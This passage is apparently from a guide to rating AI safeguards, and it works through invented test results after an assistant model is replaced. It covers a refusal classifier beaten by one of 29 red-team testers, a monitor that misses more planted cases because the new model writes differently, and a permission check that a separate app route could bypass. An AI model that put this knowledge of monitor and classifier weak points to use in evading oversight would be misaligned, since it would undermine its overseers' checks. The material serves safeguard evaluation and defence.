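"Formally verified" can also describe a model of a program rather than the program in use. The developers of Cedar, an open-source language for writing permissions, proved properties of a model written in Lean but wrote the production code separately in Rust. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), they check that the two agree by running large numbers of random tests, so part of the assurance for the running program comes from testing. A buyer who hears that the fictional permission check is verified should ask which version the proof covers.

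### Rating the safeguards again after a change of model

Suppose the developer hires 29 new testers to attack the classifier, and all of them fail. The classifier is now at L2 for both claims. The developer then replaces the assistant with a new generation of the model, which is a major change, and leaves everything else alone.

Under R-BED's rules for changes, the refusal results become invalid at once, and the evidence for the classifier and the monitor, which read the assistant's replies, needs a retest. Nothing in the permission check's proof depends on how the assistant behaves. The developer repeats the tests, again with invented results:

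| Safeguard and claim | Old level | New result | 95% bound | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, plain requests | L0 | 0 of 300 answered | At most 0.99% answered | L0 |
| Classifier, plain requests | L2 | 0 of 3,000 missed | At most 0.1% missed | L2 |
| Classifier, 40-hour attackers | L2 | 1 of 29 testers succeeds | At most 15% succeed | L1 |
| Monitor, planted cases | L2 | 184 of 200 caught | At least 88% caught | L1 |
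| Permission check | L1 or L2 | No retest | Proof still valid | Unchanged |

The monitor's software hasn't changed, but the new assistant writes differently, and the monitor now misses 16 cases instead of ten. It still catches 92%, which is above the 90% threshold, but the lower bound on that rate is not. The monitor therefore drops to L1 and the claim becomes Unresolved. The claim is not Refuted, because the true rate may well be above 90%.

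The classifier drops to L1 for skilled attackers because one tester succeeded. A new exercise would need 46 testers to meet the 10% threshold with one success. The developer will also want to repair the weakness the tester found. Even a small repair means testing the classifier again, including on the 3,000 plain requests, even though it has just passed that test.

The Fréchet limit on joint misses stays at 0.1% because it depends only on the classifier's result for plain requests. But any measurement of the overlap between the classifier and the monitor is now out of date, so the developer can no longer use the lower figure it supported.

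The permission check keeps its rating as long as every request still goes through it. If the new assistant also has a phone app that connects to the model by another route, people who are not on the approved list may be able to use the assistant even though the proof is still correct.
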